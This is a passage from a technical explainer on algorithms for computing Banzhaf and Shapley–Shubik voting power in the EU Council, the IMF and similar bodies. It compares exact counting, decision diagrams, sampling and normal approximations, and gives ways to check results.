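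| China | 3.81% | 2.83% | 3.80% | 3.46% | 3.73% |
| Australia | 1.31% | 1.88% | 1.25% | 1.20% | 1.26% |
| Afghanistan | 0.09% | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

At an 85% quota, Germany and China have almost the same Banzhaf index, although Germany has one and a half times as many votes. With the 2016 votes, only about one coalition in 87,000 reaches that quota. Those that do nearly always include all the large members and have few votes to spare, so losing any one of those members would put them below the quota. The United States has more than 15% of the votes, so it has a veto and is a swing member of every winning coalition. Yet its normalised index is barely higher than Japan's.

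Because each Banzhaf calculation took seconds, Kurz could repeat it for 1,001 quotas between 0% and 100%. The five largest members have almost equal shares of Banzhaf power at quotas below 15% or above 85%. Between about 25% and 75%, their shares change sharply with small changes in the quota, and the United States has its largest share near 50%.

Kurz also estimated computing times for an imaginary IMF of 1,000 members with similar weights. The Banzhaf indices would take about 8 minutes. The Shapley–Shubik indices would take four days, or less than seven hours on 16 processors.

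### The Council in tens of thousands and in single persons

The 2022 populations of the Council's 27 states add up to 44,751 units of 10,000 people. A coalition can have any of 44,752 totals and 28 sizes, from 0 to 27, so the table has about 1.25 million entries. Adding the 27 states takes at most 34 million steps, and removing them takes at most another 34 million. The total of 68 million is about half the number of coalitions and about a sixth of the 430 million steps that direct enumeration needs with a Gray code.

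Counting the absent states reduces the work much further. A winning coalition can have at most 12 absent states, and if more than three are absent, their combined population can be at most 15,662 units. The table then needs only 15,663 totals and 13 sizes, about 204,000 entries, and the whole calculation takes 11 million steps. The only complication is that when three states are absent, the coalition wins whatever their population. A fourth state then has a swing if the combined population of all four exceeds the limit. The program finds the number of these cases by counting the trios that stay within the limit even with the fourth state, then subtracting that count from 2,600, the number of ways to choose three of the other 26 states.

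The next table applies this method to two sizes of Council and two units of population. The Union of 36 is assumed to have 520 million inhabitants and to need 20 states for a majority.

| Members | Unit of population | Entries in the table | Steps, counting by weight | Steps, direct enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 10,000 people | 204,000 | 11 million | 430 million |
| 27 | 1 person | 2.0 billion | 110 billion | 430 million |
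| 36 | 10,000 people | 309,000 | 22 million | 200 to 300 billion |
| 36 | 1 person | 3.1 billion | 223 billion | 200 to 300 billion |

With populations in units of 10,000, adding nine members only doubles the work of counting by weight, but it multiplies the steps in direct enumeration by about 500. With unrounded populations and 27 members, counting by weight takes about 250 times as many steps as direct enumeration. The table then has 15 times as many entries as there are coalitions, so most entries are zero. The full table, with all 28 coalition sizes and every total up to 447.5 million, would have 12.5 billion entries.

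The running time is pseudo-polynomial, so each extra digit of precision in the populations multiplies the work by ten. For the Council of 27, the two methods take the same number of steps when populations are measured in units of about 250 people. With coarser units, counting by weight is faster, but its results are exact only for the rounded populations.

For a Union of 36 members with populations counted in single persons, direct enumeration and the table method need roughly the same number of steps. Direct enumeration would still be easier, because it needs only a few kilobytes of memory, while the table has more than three billion entries.

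## Shortcuts for large population figures

Two other exact methods avoid the table of totals, which becomes very long when the population figures are not rounded. Their running time depends mainly on the number of members, so they take about as long whether Germany counts as 8,320 units or as 83,203,320 people.

### Splitting the membership in two

Klinz and Woeginger's *Faster algorithms for computing power indices in weighted voting games* (2005) adapts an idea that Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published in 1974 for the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items that fit a weight limit. To find one member's swings, the program divides the other members into two halves and lists all the subsets of each half with their total weights. Any coalition of the others consists of one subset from each list, so the program counts the pairs whose combined weight makes the member's vote decisive.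 It can do this without forming every pair.

In the body of five, with weights 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 6, A has a swing when the other members in favour have 2 to 5 votes between them. One half of the other four members is B and C, and the other half is D and E. The four subsets of D and E have totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| Subset of B and C | Total | D and E must have | Matching subsets of D and E |
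|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | at most 2 | 4 |
| B C | 4 | at most 1 | 3 |

The matches add up to 11, as in the hand count. As the total for B and C rises, the range that the total for D and E must fall in moves down. If both lists are in order of weight, the program can keep a marker at each end of this range. The markers only move down the D and E list, so each passes through it once and the program doesn't have to try every pair. If all the weights and the quota were a million times larger, the two lists would still have four entries each, but the table of totals would grow from 11 entries to 10,000,001.

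Sorting the lists takes little time if the program builds them one member at a time. The old list is already sorted, and so is a copy of it with the new member's weight added to every total. Merging the two takes one step per entry.

To compute one state's voting power in a Council of 27, the program splits the other 26 states into two halves of 13, each with 8,192 subsets. For a single weighted game, building the two sorted lists takes about 33,000 steps and matching them takes another 33,000. The 26 states have 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 coalitions, about a thousand times the total number of steps, but the program handles only the 8,192 + 8,192 subsets of the two halves.

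The Council's rule also depends on the number of states, so the program sorts each half's subsets by population separately for each size and then matches every size in one half with every size in the other. For example, when counting Germany's swings, it matches the 1,716 subsets of seven states from one half with the 715 subsets of nine from the other, which makes 1,226,940 pairs. With 16 other states in favour, Germany has a swing if their combined population is between 207,693,223 and 290,896,542. The program counts the pairs in this range in at most 4,862 steps. For other numbers of states, the limits are the same as in the table method, so the blocking-minority rule again needs no extra work.

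The matching takes at most 195,000 steps per state over all the sizes. Computing both indices for all 27 states with exact populations takes about 6 million steps, including those for the lists, compared with 11 million for the table with populations in units of 10,000. The next table gives the step counts for exact populations, again assuming that a Union of 36 needs 20 states for a majority.

| Members | Splitting in two | Direct enumeration | Counting by weight |
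|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 6 million | 430 million | 110 billion |
| 36 | 245 million | 200 to 300 billion | 223 billion |

This method uses more memory because the program has to keep both lists. For the Council the amount is trivial, since 16,384 populations of four bytes each take 64 kilobytes. But the lists double in length with every two members added. In a body of 61 they would take about 8.6 gigabytes, and for the 188 members of the IMF each would have about 10²⁸ entries.

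Kurz gives the running time of Klinz and Woeginger's method for one member as proportional to n × 2ⁿᐟ² for the Shapley–Shubik index and n² × 2ⁿᐟ² for the Banzhaf index. These must be the wrong way round. The Shapley–Shubik index uses the number of swings for each coalition size, and these add up to the total that the Banzhaf index uses, so the Banzhaf index cannot take longer to compute.

### Merging coalitions with the same future

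The Python package *power-bdd*, which Kovács and colleagues used for their enlargement study, implements an algorithm from *Power indices of simple games and vector-weighted majority games* (Bolus, 2011). The algorithm uses binary decision diagrams, which engineers originally developed for designing and checking electronic circuits. Bolus's doctoral thesis, *A QOBDD-based Approach to Simple Games* (2012), gives a fuller account.

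The members vote in a fixed order. At any point, the result depends only on how many votes the proposal still needs and who has yet to vote. In the body of five, A alone has 4 votes, and so do B and C together. Once A, B and C have voted, either coalition needs two more votes from D and E, so the program merges them into one case.

Each row of the next table represents a node, a point in the diagram where one member votes. The "wins" columns give the number of voting patterns among the remaining members that pass the proposal after that member votes yes or no.

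| Node | Member | Votes needed | Yes leads to | No leads to | Ways to get here | Wins after yes | Wins after no | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | B | 2 | won | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 6 | 5 | lost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | C | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | C | 3 | 7 | lost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | D | 1 | won | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
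| 7 | D | 2 | 8 | lost | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | E | 1 | won | lost | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Without merging, the diagram would be a tree with 31 nodes. The program fills in "ways to get here" from the top down, adding each node's number to the numbers of the nodes it leads to, and fills in the wins from the bottom up. At node 2, for example, a yes from B passes the proposal whatever C, D and E do, which gives eight winning patterns.

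Subtracting the wins after a no from the wins after a yes gives the number of patterns in which this member's vote decides the outcome. Multiplying that by the number of ways to reach the node gives the member's swings there. B has 4 + 1 = 5 swings, C has 2 + 1 = 3 and D has 1 + 2 = 3, matching the hand count.

One pass down and one pass up are enough for all the members, whereas Klinz and Woeginger's method of splitting the members in two starts again for each member. Bolus points out that computing the Banzhaf indices of a weighted voting game therefore takes n times less work in the worst case, where n is the number of members.

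For the Shapley–Shubik index, each number becomes a list of counts by coalition size. The two coalitions that lead to node 7 are A alone and B with C. D needs E's support in both cases, so its two swings there are at sizes 2 and 3, not counting D. According to Berghammer and Bolus (2010), *Problem Solving on Simple Games via Bdds*, the computation for all members' Banzhaf indices is proportional to the number of nodes, and the Shapley–Shubik indices take up to n² times as much.

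### Why exact populations can still merge

With exact population figures, two groups of states almost never have the same total. The program can still merge two groups if every combination of the remaining members' votes gives the same result for both. Suppose the last two members have weights 3 and 2. Their possible totals are 0, 2, 3 and 5, so a proposal that needs 4 more units of weight and one that needs 5 both pass only if both members vote yes.

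Bolus's program stores the range of needs that each node covers, which here is more than 3 and up to 5. When it reaches a new need, it first checks whether an existing node for the same member covers it. This lets it build the merged diagram directly, without constructing the full tree.

These ranges also limit the size of the diagram. After k members have voted, there are at most 2ᵏ partial coalitions. The m members still to vote have at most 2ᵐ different totals, which divide the possible needs into at most 2ᵐ + 1 ranges. The diagram can therefore be wide only in the middle. For 27 members and a single weighted test, it has at most about 33,000 nodes, however large the weights are. For n members, the limit grows in proportion to 2ⁿᐟ², as with splitting in two. Bolus credits this result to Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, who proved it in 1994.

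### Combining the Council's tests

A program can build a separate diagram for each of the Council's three tests and then combine them. To join the population test and the 15-state test with "and", it follows both diagrams from the top at the same time, casting the same votes in each. It creates one node in the new diagram for each distinct pair of positions it reaches. A path through the new diagram ends in a win only if it does so in both old ones. To join the result with the 24-state test by "or", the program repeats the procedure but records a win if either diagram does.

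Bolus builds the present rule this way, as "(15 states and population) or 24 states". With populations in units of 10,000, the diagram has 4,134 nodes. Exact populations could make it larger, but by the same reasoning as for a single test, it can have at most about 140,000 nodes, roughly a thousandth of the number of coalitions.

The blocking-minority rule adds very few nodes to a decision diagram. Suppose Germany, France and Italy all vote no. The other 24 states have only 53% of the population, so the proposal would fail without the rule, but with it the proposal passes if all 24 vote yes. If any other large trio votes no, every state still to vote must likewise vote yes, so these branches merge. Each of the 21 coalitions that the rule affects with the 2022 populations follows a path of 27 nodes, so the rule can add at most 21 × 27 = 567 nodes, and fewer in practice because the paths overlap.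 Leaving the rule out for simplicity, as Kovács and colleagues did, therefore saves almost no computation with a decision diagram.

### When the diagram grows too large

Bolus measured the diagrams of several real voting bodies. His counts are slightly higher than the method above would give, because he also keeps nodes for members who vote after the result is certain. By his definition, the body of five has 14 nodes instead of eight.

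| Body | Members | Tests | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 | 2 | 53 |
| German Bundesrat, 2012 | 16 | 1 | 162 |
| Council, Nice rule | 27 | 3 | 635 |
| Council, present rule | 27 | 3 | 4,134 |
| US Electoral College, 2004–2008 | 51 | 1 | 4,558 |
| US federal legislation (Congress, president and vice president) | 537 | 7 | 141,650 |
| IMF with an 85% quota, 2009 | 186 | 1 | 15,712,104 |

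The number of members is a poor guide to the size of the computation. Partial coalitions can be merged when the same additional members would make them win. The 537 people who take part in US federal legislation fall into a few classes with equal votes, so many partial coalitions can be merged. The IMF's members have many different and fairly large weights, so few of their partial coalitions can be merged.

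The order in which the members vote can matter even more. Suppose a body has 26 members, two with each of the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096, and a quota of 8,192. If one member of each weight votes first, from lightest to heaviest, these 13 members can produce every total from 0 to 8,191. The other 13 can produce the same totals, so they can make up any shortfall exactly, except the 8,192 votes needed after a total of 0. Each total therefore needs a different set of later votes to win, so no two totals can share a node, and the diagram has 8,192 nodes at this point alone. If all the members vote from heaviest to lightest instead, the whole diagram has at most 403 nodes.

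Aziz and Paterson had left open whether the Banzhaf index is easy to compute when each weight divides the next larger one, as in [20; 16, 8, 4, 2, 1]. Bolus showed with diagrams that it is, because in this case the diagram grows only with the square of the number of members. For 27 members, ordered from lightest to heaviest, it has at most 405 nodes.

Such patterns arise by chance. Bolus also generated random games with a quota of half the total weight. With weights of up to 10, the diagrams stayed small, but with weights of up to a million their size grew exponentially with the number of members. When the weights are both large and irregular, the method is therefore limited in the same way as splitting in two, because the work doubles with every two members.

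Few published comparisons measure the diagram method's speed against that of dynamic programming. Kovács and colleagues report that Wilms, in 2020, found the diagram method much faster "in certain situations", but they do not say which situations or by how much. The most likely situations are rules with several tests. For the Nice rule, with population measured in thousandths of the EU total, as in Bolus, a dynamic programming table of votes, states and population has 346 × 28 × 1,001 entries (about 9.7 million), while the diagram has 635 nodes.

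For the IMF, however, Kurz's table method has the advantage. With the 2009 votes, counting the absent members' votes takes a table of about 333,000 entries, which the program overwrites as it adds each member. The diagram has 15.7 million nodes, and the program must keep them all because it goes through them both downwards and upwards. Bolus acknowledges that the diagram method needs more memory. Kurz's method is the better choice for a body with one weighted test, many members and moderate weights.

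## Estimating power instead of counting it

A power index is a probability, so a program can estimate it from a random sample of votes. Mann and Shapley did this for the US Electoral College, which then had 50 members, in the 1960 RAND memorandum *Values of Large Games, IV*, before they calculated the index exactly.

### Random coalitions and random orderings

To estimate a member's Banzhaf index, the program tosses a coin for each of the other members, forms a coalition of those with heads and checks whether the member has a swing there. The estimate is the share of samples with a swing. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the program puts all the members in a random order and finds the pivotal one. Each member's estimate is the share of orderings in which it is pivotal. The same orderings give estimates for all members, and these add up to 1.

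Leech's lecture notes mix the two methods, which gives wrong results. They suggest sampling coalitions and multiplying each swing by the Shapley–Shubik factor s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. The index is the sum of these products over all coalitions of the other members, but a sample gives their average, so for 27 members the result is 67,108,864 times too small. Multiplying by that number corrects the average, but the estimate still varies greatly between samples, because a swing at a coalition of 13 then counts 0.24 and a swing at a coalition of 23 counts 956. Random orderings avoid this problem because the number of members ahead of any given member is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 26.

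### How many samples are enough

Mann and Shapley gave no full analysis of the sampling error. Bachrach and colleagues point out that the inequality they use for this themselves, by Wassily Hoeffding, dates from 1963. It shows that an estimate lies within ε of the true index with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

k = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and k is about 1.84 million. The number of members does not appear in the formula, so the same sample size is enough for a body of 27 members or 400. For the error bound to hold for all n members at once, the program has to divide the 5% risk among them, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2n/δ).

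The error shrinks only with the square root of the sample, so each further digit takes 100 times as many samples:

| Allowed error | Guaranteed, one member | Guaranteed, all 27 members | Malta, from its variance | Germany, from its variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.84 million | 3.49 million | 32,000 | 564,000 |
| 0.0001 | 184 million | 349 million | 3.2 million | 56 million |
| 0.00001 | 18 billion | 35 billion | 316 million | 5.6 billion |

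For an error of 0.0001, the guaranteed sample is larger than the number of coalitions in the Council. Hoeffding's formula gives such a large sample because it has to hold for any index, including the worst case of one half. The estimate for a small state varies much less. If the true index is φ, about 95% of estimates from k orderings differ from it by at most 1.96 × √(φ(1 − φ)/k). The last two columns use this formula with Shapley–Shubik indices of 0.83% for Malta and 17.87% for Germany.

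This second formula is approximate because it assumes the sampling error follows a bell curve. Bachrach and colleagues reject it for ranking members, where small errors in many confidence levels would add up. The guaranteed formula proved cautious in their tests on random games of 12 members, where between about a fifth and two fifths of the prescribed sample was enough. Games of this size don't need sampling, though, because the other 11 members can form only 2,048 coalitions, fewer than the 3,506 samples the formula prescribes for an error of 0.025 with 97.5% confidence.

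### Can a sample separate Malta from Luxembourg?

Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index is 0.85%, which is 0.02 percentage points more than Malta's. With 3.2 million orderings, each estimate has a margin of about 0.01 points, and the difference between the two has a margin of about 0.014 points. Luxembourg's estimate would therefore be higher in about 997 samples out of 1,000, but the estimated gap could easily be 0.01 or 0.03 points.

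Luxembourg's larger population already guarantees it an index at least as large as Malta's, so the order of the two states is the less interesting result. The program would need about 161 million orderings to measure the gap between their indices to within a tenth of its size.

Each ordering takes about 50 steps, roughly half for the shuffle and half for adding states until one is pivotal. The 3.2 million orderings take about 160 million steps, compared with 430 million for direct enumeration and 6 million for splitting the membership in two. Both exact methods give every state's index without error, whereas the sample leaves Germany's index uncertain by 0.04 points. Sampling would take 8 billion steps to measure the gap.

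### Getting more from each ordering

In simple sampling, each ordering is credited to its pivotal member and gives little information about the other 26. Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games*, found a way to credit several members from one ordering. They number the members from heaviest to lightest. If member 4 is pivotal and swaps places with member 3, then member 3 is pivotal in the new ordering, because member 3 has at least as many votes. Every ordering therefore belongs to a chain in which the pivotal member is 1, then 2, and so on down to some last member L. The program draws an ordering, follows its chain to the end and gives members 1 to L a credit of 1/L each.

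In the body of five, with weights 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 6, member A is pivotal in the ordering B, C, A, D, E. If A and B change places, B is pivotal. If B and C then change places, the order is A, B, C, D, E and B is still pivotal, so the chain ends at B, and A and B get half a point each. Of the 120 orderings, 70 belong to chains that reach all five members, 20 to chains that end at B and 30 to chains that contain only A. A's average credit is 70/120 × 1/5 + 20/120 × 1/2 + 30/120 = 54/120, which is its exact index.

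This method always gives members with equal weights equal credit, since a chain that reaches C also reaches D and E. It would have given the same estimate to all six equally powerful states in Heller's tutorial, whose estimates from simple orderings differed.

Guaranteeing an error of 0.001 for all members at once takes 1.91 million orderings instead of 3.49 million, and this number no longer grows with the number of members. The reduction is larger for small members. The smallest of 27 gets at most 1/27 from any ordering, so guaranteeing an error below 0.0001 for that member takes 253,000 orderings instead of 184 million.

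Ushioda and colleagues tested the method on the Council's Nice votes. To reach the same accuracy, simple sampling needed 25 times as many orderings for the largest member and 35 times as many for the smallest. In the Electoral College, it needed 65 times as many for the smallest member but only 2.7 times as many for the largest. Each ordering takes about five times as much work with the method, so simple sampling is still faster for the largest state.

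The method works whenever a larger member can always replace a smaller one, so it also works for the Council's present rule. It is especially good at measuring the gap between members next to each other in size, because Luxembourg gets more credit than Malta only when a chain ends exactly at Luxembourg. Measuring that gap to within a tenth would take about 74,000 orderings instead of 161 million. At 250 steps each, that is about 18 million steps, still three times as many as the fastest exact count.

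### What no sample can find

Bachrach and colleagues also proved a weaker limit for methods that choose at random which coalitions to test. If the number of tests grows at most polynomially with the number of members, the error cannot shrink faster than polynomially. In the proof, a member has a few swings scattered at random among the middle-sized coalitions, so a test has almost no chance of finding one.

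The same thing can happen in a body of 27 if a member has a single swing among the 67,108,864 coalitions of the others. A random search would need about 201 million samples, three times the number of coalitions, for a 95% chance of finding it. If k samples contain no swing, the index is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. Sampling therefore can't prove that a member is a null player, but an exact count can.

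### A curve instead of a sample

The game theorist Guillermo Owen found a different approach in 1972. Suppose each member votes yes with its own probability. The chance that the proposal passes is then a polynomial in these probabilities, called the multilinear extension because it is linear in each of them. If all the others vote yes with the same probability x, member i has a swing with probability

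fᵢ(x) = Σ xˢ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹

where the sum runs over i's swings and s is the size of the coalition. As in Straffin's two models, x = ½ gives the Banzhaf index and the average over all x from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley–Shubik index. In the body of five, A has one swing at size 1, six at size 2 and four at size 3, so its polynomial is x(1 − x)³ + 6x²(1 − x)² + 4x³(1 − x). This is 11/16 at x = ½ and averages 9/20.

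Writing out the polynomial takes as long as finding the swings. Leech (2002), in *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games*, mentions a 1994 study that could not do it for 19 members. Owen's shortcut replaces the polynomial with a bell curve, or normal distribution. The votes in favour are a sum of many independent random numbers, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. If the others have W votes in total, the mean is xW and the variance is x(1 − x) times the sum of their squared weights. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation,

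fᵢ(x) ≈ Φ((q − μ)/σ) − Φ((q − wᵢ − μ)/σ)

With an estimate, the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of coalitions. Once the program has added up the weights and their squares, each member takes only a few more steps.

The approximation fails if a few members have most of the votes. In the body of five, B has a swing when the others cast 3, 4 or 5 yes votes between them. The formula gives B a Banzhaf index of 0.497 (with both limits moved down by half a vote, the usual correction for whole numbers), but the true value is 0.3125. The bell curve peaks at the others' mean of 3.5 votes, but totals of 3 and 4 are rare because the total is mostly 5 or 6 if A votes yes and mostly 1 or 2 if A votes no.

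### Counting the large members, approximating the rest

Leech's remedy is to go through every combination of votes by the m largest members and, for each one, use a bell curve for the votes of the smaller members. The program multiplies each result by the probability of that combination and adds up the products. For the Shapley–Shubik index, it also averages over x numerically.

In the body of five, handling only A exactly is enough. If A votes yes, B has a swing when C, D and E cast at most 1 yes vote between them, and the bell curve gives this a probability of 0.500. If A votes no, B has a swing only if all three vote yes, for which the curve gives 0.124. The average is 0.312, which is almost exactly right.

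Leech applied the method to the IMF, which had 178 members in his data. The United States had 17.55% of the votes, Japan 6.30% and the Marshall Islands 0.01%. The table shows the errors as percentages of the index itself. When the method handles no members exactly, it is the same as Owen's.

| Members handled exactly | United States, Banzhaf | Japan, Banzhaf | Marshall Islands, Banzhaf | Japan, Shapley–Shubik |
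|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92% | 35.11% | 27.38% | 1.89% |
| 1 | 0.92% | −3.47% | −3.29% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.09% | −0.36% | −0.20% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.01% | −0.04% | −0.02% | 0.00% |

The American vote splits the possible totals into two groups, as A's did, and half the total votes falls in the gap between them. The error is smaller for the Shapley–Shubik index because averaging over all levels of support fills the gap. Leech had no exact count for the IMF, so he measured the errors against the method's own results with 15 members handled exactly. He had checked the program against known results for smaller games, including the Electoral College.

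The errors don't always shrink steadily as m rises. Leech also made up a body of 100 members in which the largest had 29% of the votes and the next two had 20% and 12%. The Banzhaf error for the sixth-largest member was 25% with Owen's method, 6% with one member handled exactly and 23% with four, before it fell to 0.5% with eight. A user therefore has to raise m until the results stop changing. Each additional member handled exactly doubles the work, but ten members require only 1,024 combinations.

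### A bell curve for the double majority

The Council's rule also depends on the number of states, so a single bell curve for the population is not enough. Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018), in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, use one curve for coalitions of exactly the size at which the state count matters and another for all larger ones. A random group of k states out of M has on average k/M of their combined population. Its variance is

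(k/M)(1 − k/M) × M/(M − 1) × (sum of the squared shares − (sum of the shares)²/M)

The paper's formula subtracts the square of the average share once instead of M times. For Malta in the Council of 27, this makes the standard deviation 23% too large.

With the correct variance and the 2022 populations, the approximation divides Malta's Banzhaf index into two parts. The first is the probability that Malta is the deciding 15th state. Exactly 14 of the other 26 states vote yes with probability 0.144, and when they do, they and Malta together have enough population with probability 0.193, which gives 0.028. The second is the probability that Malta's population supplies the missing people, which is only about 0.001. So about 97% of Malta's power comes from being the 15th state.

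This helps to explain why Brexit lowered the normalised Banzhaf indices of the eight smallest states, Malta's by 4.4%. The number of states needed fell from 16 of 28 to 15 of 27, and the chance that the states supporting a proposal, not counting Malta, are exactly one short rose from 13.0% to 14.4%. But a group one state short now averages 53.8% of the others' population instead of 55.6%, so it reaches the 65% population threshold less often. These two changes nearly cancel, and Malta's absolute index rose by about 0.6%. Its share fell because the sum of all members' Banzhaf indices rose by 5.2%.

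The formula also gives a smooth curve for states of any size, including hypothetical ones, which shows the effect of the voting rule apart from the EU's particular populations. Kirsch and colleagues found that the curve, like the exact values, has different patterns for small and large states after Brexit, and they conclude that the double majority itself causes this. The exact values also show a jump between Romania and Poland and an irregular order among Poland, Spain and Italy. Neither appears on the curve, so Kirsch and colleagues attribute both to the small number of large states.

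The approximation is good for small states and poor for large ones. Six of the 28 members had about 70% of the population, so their votes divide the possible totals into groups, as America's votes did in the IMF. After the United Kingdom leaves, estimating the power of one large state leaves only four others to smooth the totals. Counting every combination of the large states' votes exactly, as in Leech's method, should remove most of this error, but the result would no longer be a simple curve.

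### When an estimate is worth having

For a Council of 25 or 27, an exact count takes less work than a sample accurate enough to compare small states. Sampling makes sense there only if testing a coalition is very slow, for example because each test runs a long simulation. At one second per test, testing all 134 million coalitions would take more than four years. A program can find the pivotal member of an ordering in about five tests by repeatedly halving the range of possible positions, so sampling 10,000 orderings would take 14 hours. The margin of error would then be 0.75 percentage points for Germany and 0.18 for Malta. These margins are narrow enough to describe the large states but too wide to rank the small ones.

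The Electoral College, with 51 members, no longer needs estimates because a table covering its 538 votes is short. Even if each state's weight were its exact population, splitting the membership in two would still be feasible. Estimation becomes necessary at around 60 members if the weights are large and irregular, because the lists for the two halves are too big for an ordinary computer's memory.

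With several hundred members, whether exact computation is practical depends on the size of the weights. Kurz computed exact indices for the IMF's 188 members, with 3.6 million votes, in minutes. A company with 400 shareholders and a billion shares is much harder, because the table for the Shapley–Shubik index would have up to 400 billion entries. Leech used his method for companies with more than 400 shareholders. It suits them well because a few owners often hold most of the shares.

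Sampling random orderings also works for such a company, but mainly for the large shareholders. The smallest member of Leech's made-up body has a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.00000009, and simple sampling would need more than 4 billion orderings to estimate it to within 10%. The bell-curve approximation avoids this problem with tiny members.

A member's share of the votes is sometimes a good enough estimate of its power. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating power by weights*, gives error bounds for bodies where power is nearly proportional to weight and proves that no such approximation exists for other cases. Whether the estimate is good depends on both the quota and the index. In the IMF, for example, Germany's share of the votes is close to its Shapley–Shubik index but about twice its normalised Banzhaf index at the 85% quota.

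## Checking a result

A faulty program usually still prints a plausible list of positive numbers, and normalised values add up to 1 however wrong the counts are. A few identities hold in every voting body where an extra yes vote never turns a win into a loss, so they can reveal some faults without outside information. They test the counting but not whether the program uses the right voting rule, so a check also needs a body whose correct results are already known.

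### Four tests that need no outside data

The first check is that the Shapley–Shubik indices sum to 1. Any other total means that the program has missed swings, counted some twice or used wrong factorials.

The same sum for the normalised Banzhaf index reveals only copying errors. In an example with six members, [9; 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1], Leech prints 0.003846 for one of the two smallest members and 0.03846 for the other. The printed column adds up to 0.965 instead of 1 because the first figure has an extra zero.

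The next check is to compare the members with each other. Members with equal weights must have equal power, and under the Council's present rule a state with more people never has less power than a smaller one. A violation often means that the program has sorted the populations but not the names, or that a loop leaves out the first or last member. All 27 populations in the 2022 data differ, so testing for equality requires an artificial case, such as giving Malta the population of Luxembourg. It is best to compare swing counts rather than printed indices, because rounding can hide differences. In Kurz's tables for the IMF, several countries seem to have the same power at five decimal places, but only France and the United Kingdom have exactly equal power.

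For programs that sample, differences between the results for members with equal weight give a rough idea of the error. The Perl script in *Calculation of Voting Power* prints no margin of error, and its documentation recommends this comparison instead. The comparison gives little information about the error for members whose weight nobody shares, and these are often the largest.

The other two tests use the number of winning coalitions, W, and the number that include member i, Wᵢ. As in direct enumeration, a member's swings ηᵢ equal the winning coalitions that include it minus those that do not. So ηᵢ = Wᵢ − (W − Wᵢ), which gives

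Wᵢ = (W + ηᵢ) / 2

The number of winning coalitions that contain member i, Wᵢ, is half the total number of winning coalitions, W, plus half of that member's swings, ηᵢ. So ηᵢ = 2Wᵢ − W. Since 2Wᵢ is even, every ηᵢ has the same parity as W, and the members' swing counts are either all odd or all even.

The parity test comes first because it needs only the swing counts, which must be all even or all odd. It reveals isolated errors, such as a swing lost when two processors update the same tally at once. If a body has a null player, whose count is 0, all the counts must be even. The number of winning coalitions has the same parity as the swing counts. Kurz's 52-digit number of winning coalitions for the IMF ends in 2, so all 188 of his swing counts for that quota must be even.

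The test with Wᵢ is most useful for programs that compute only the Banzhaf index, since they have no meaningful sum to check. It works only if the program counts Wᵢ separately. By default, EPIC, the software of Staudacher and colleagues, calculates Wᵢ from the identity being tested, so the test cannot detect errors, but users can switch to a direct count.

### Four versions of one small program

The five-member body [6; 4, 3, 1, 1, 1] shows which errors the tests can and cannot find. An enumeration program compares totals with the quota twice, first to check whether a coalition wins and then whether it loses after a member leaves. In the code of *Voting power (2)*, these comparisons are "at least q" and "less than q".

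| Version | W | Swings of A, B, C, D, E | Sum of Shapley–Shubik indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13 | 11, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 1 |
| "More than 6" wins, "less than 6" loses | 9 | 8, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| "More than 6" wins, "6 or less" loses | 9 | 9, 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Table method, range of totals starts one vote too low | 13 | 14, 8, 6, 6, 6 | 8/5 |

If the first comparison is wrong, a coalition with exactly 6 votes neither wins nor loses. The normalised Banzhaf values are then 2/3, 1/3 and three zeros, which look reasonable, but the Shapley–Shubik values do not sum to 1. In the last version, the swing counts are all even, so comparing them reveals no error. But W is 13, so a member with 14 swings would belong to (13 + 14)/2 winning coalitions, which is not a whole number.

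The third version passes every test. Its two comparisons agree, so it correctly computes the power indices of a different body, one with a quota of 7. The identities hold for both bodies, so checking them cannot detect the error.

In the Council, writing "more than" instead of "at least" hardly matters for the population requirement, because 65% of the 2022 total is not a whole number of people. For the number of states, it raises the requirement from 15 to 16 and lowers the share of winning coalitions from 13.2% to roughly 10%.

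### Numbers that the computer cannot hold

Rounding errors in binary fractions can reverse a comparison with the quota. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.35 + 0.30 gives 0.6499999999999999, which is less than the stored value of 0.65. A program that adds up population shares would therefore reject two states with 35% and 30% of the population. Similarly, 0.55 × 100 gives 55.00000000000001, so a program that rounds this up would require 56 states out of 100 instead of 55.

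With exact populations, few coalitions fall exactly on the 65% threshold. If a program uses shares rounded to hundredths of a percent, however, around 20,000 coalitions of the 27 states add up to exactly 65.00%, and tiny errors in the computed sums determine which of them win.

Comparing whole numbers avoids rounding errors in the 65% population test. A coalition with P of the EU's T inhabitants passes if 20 × P ≥ 13 × T. For 2022, 13 × T is about 5.8 billion, which is too large for a 32-bit integer, so the program needs 64-bit integers.

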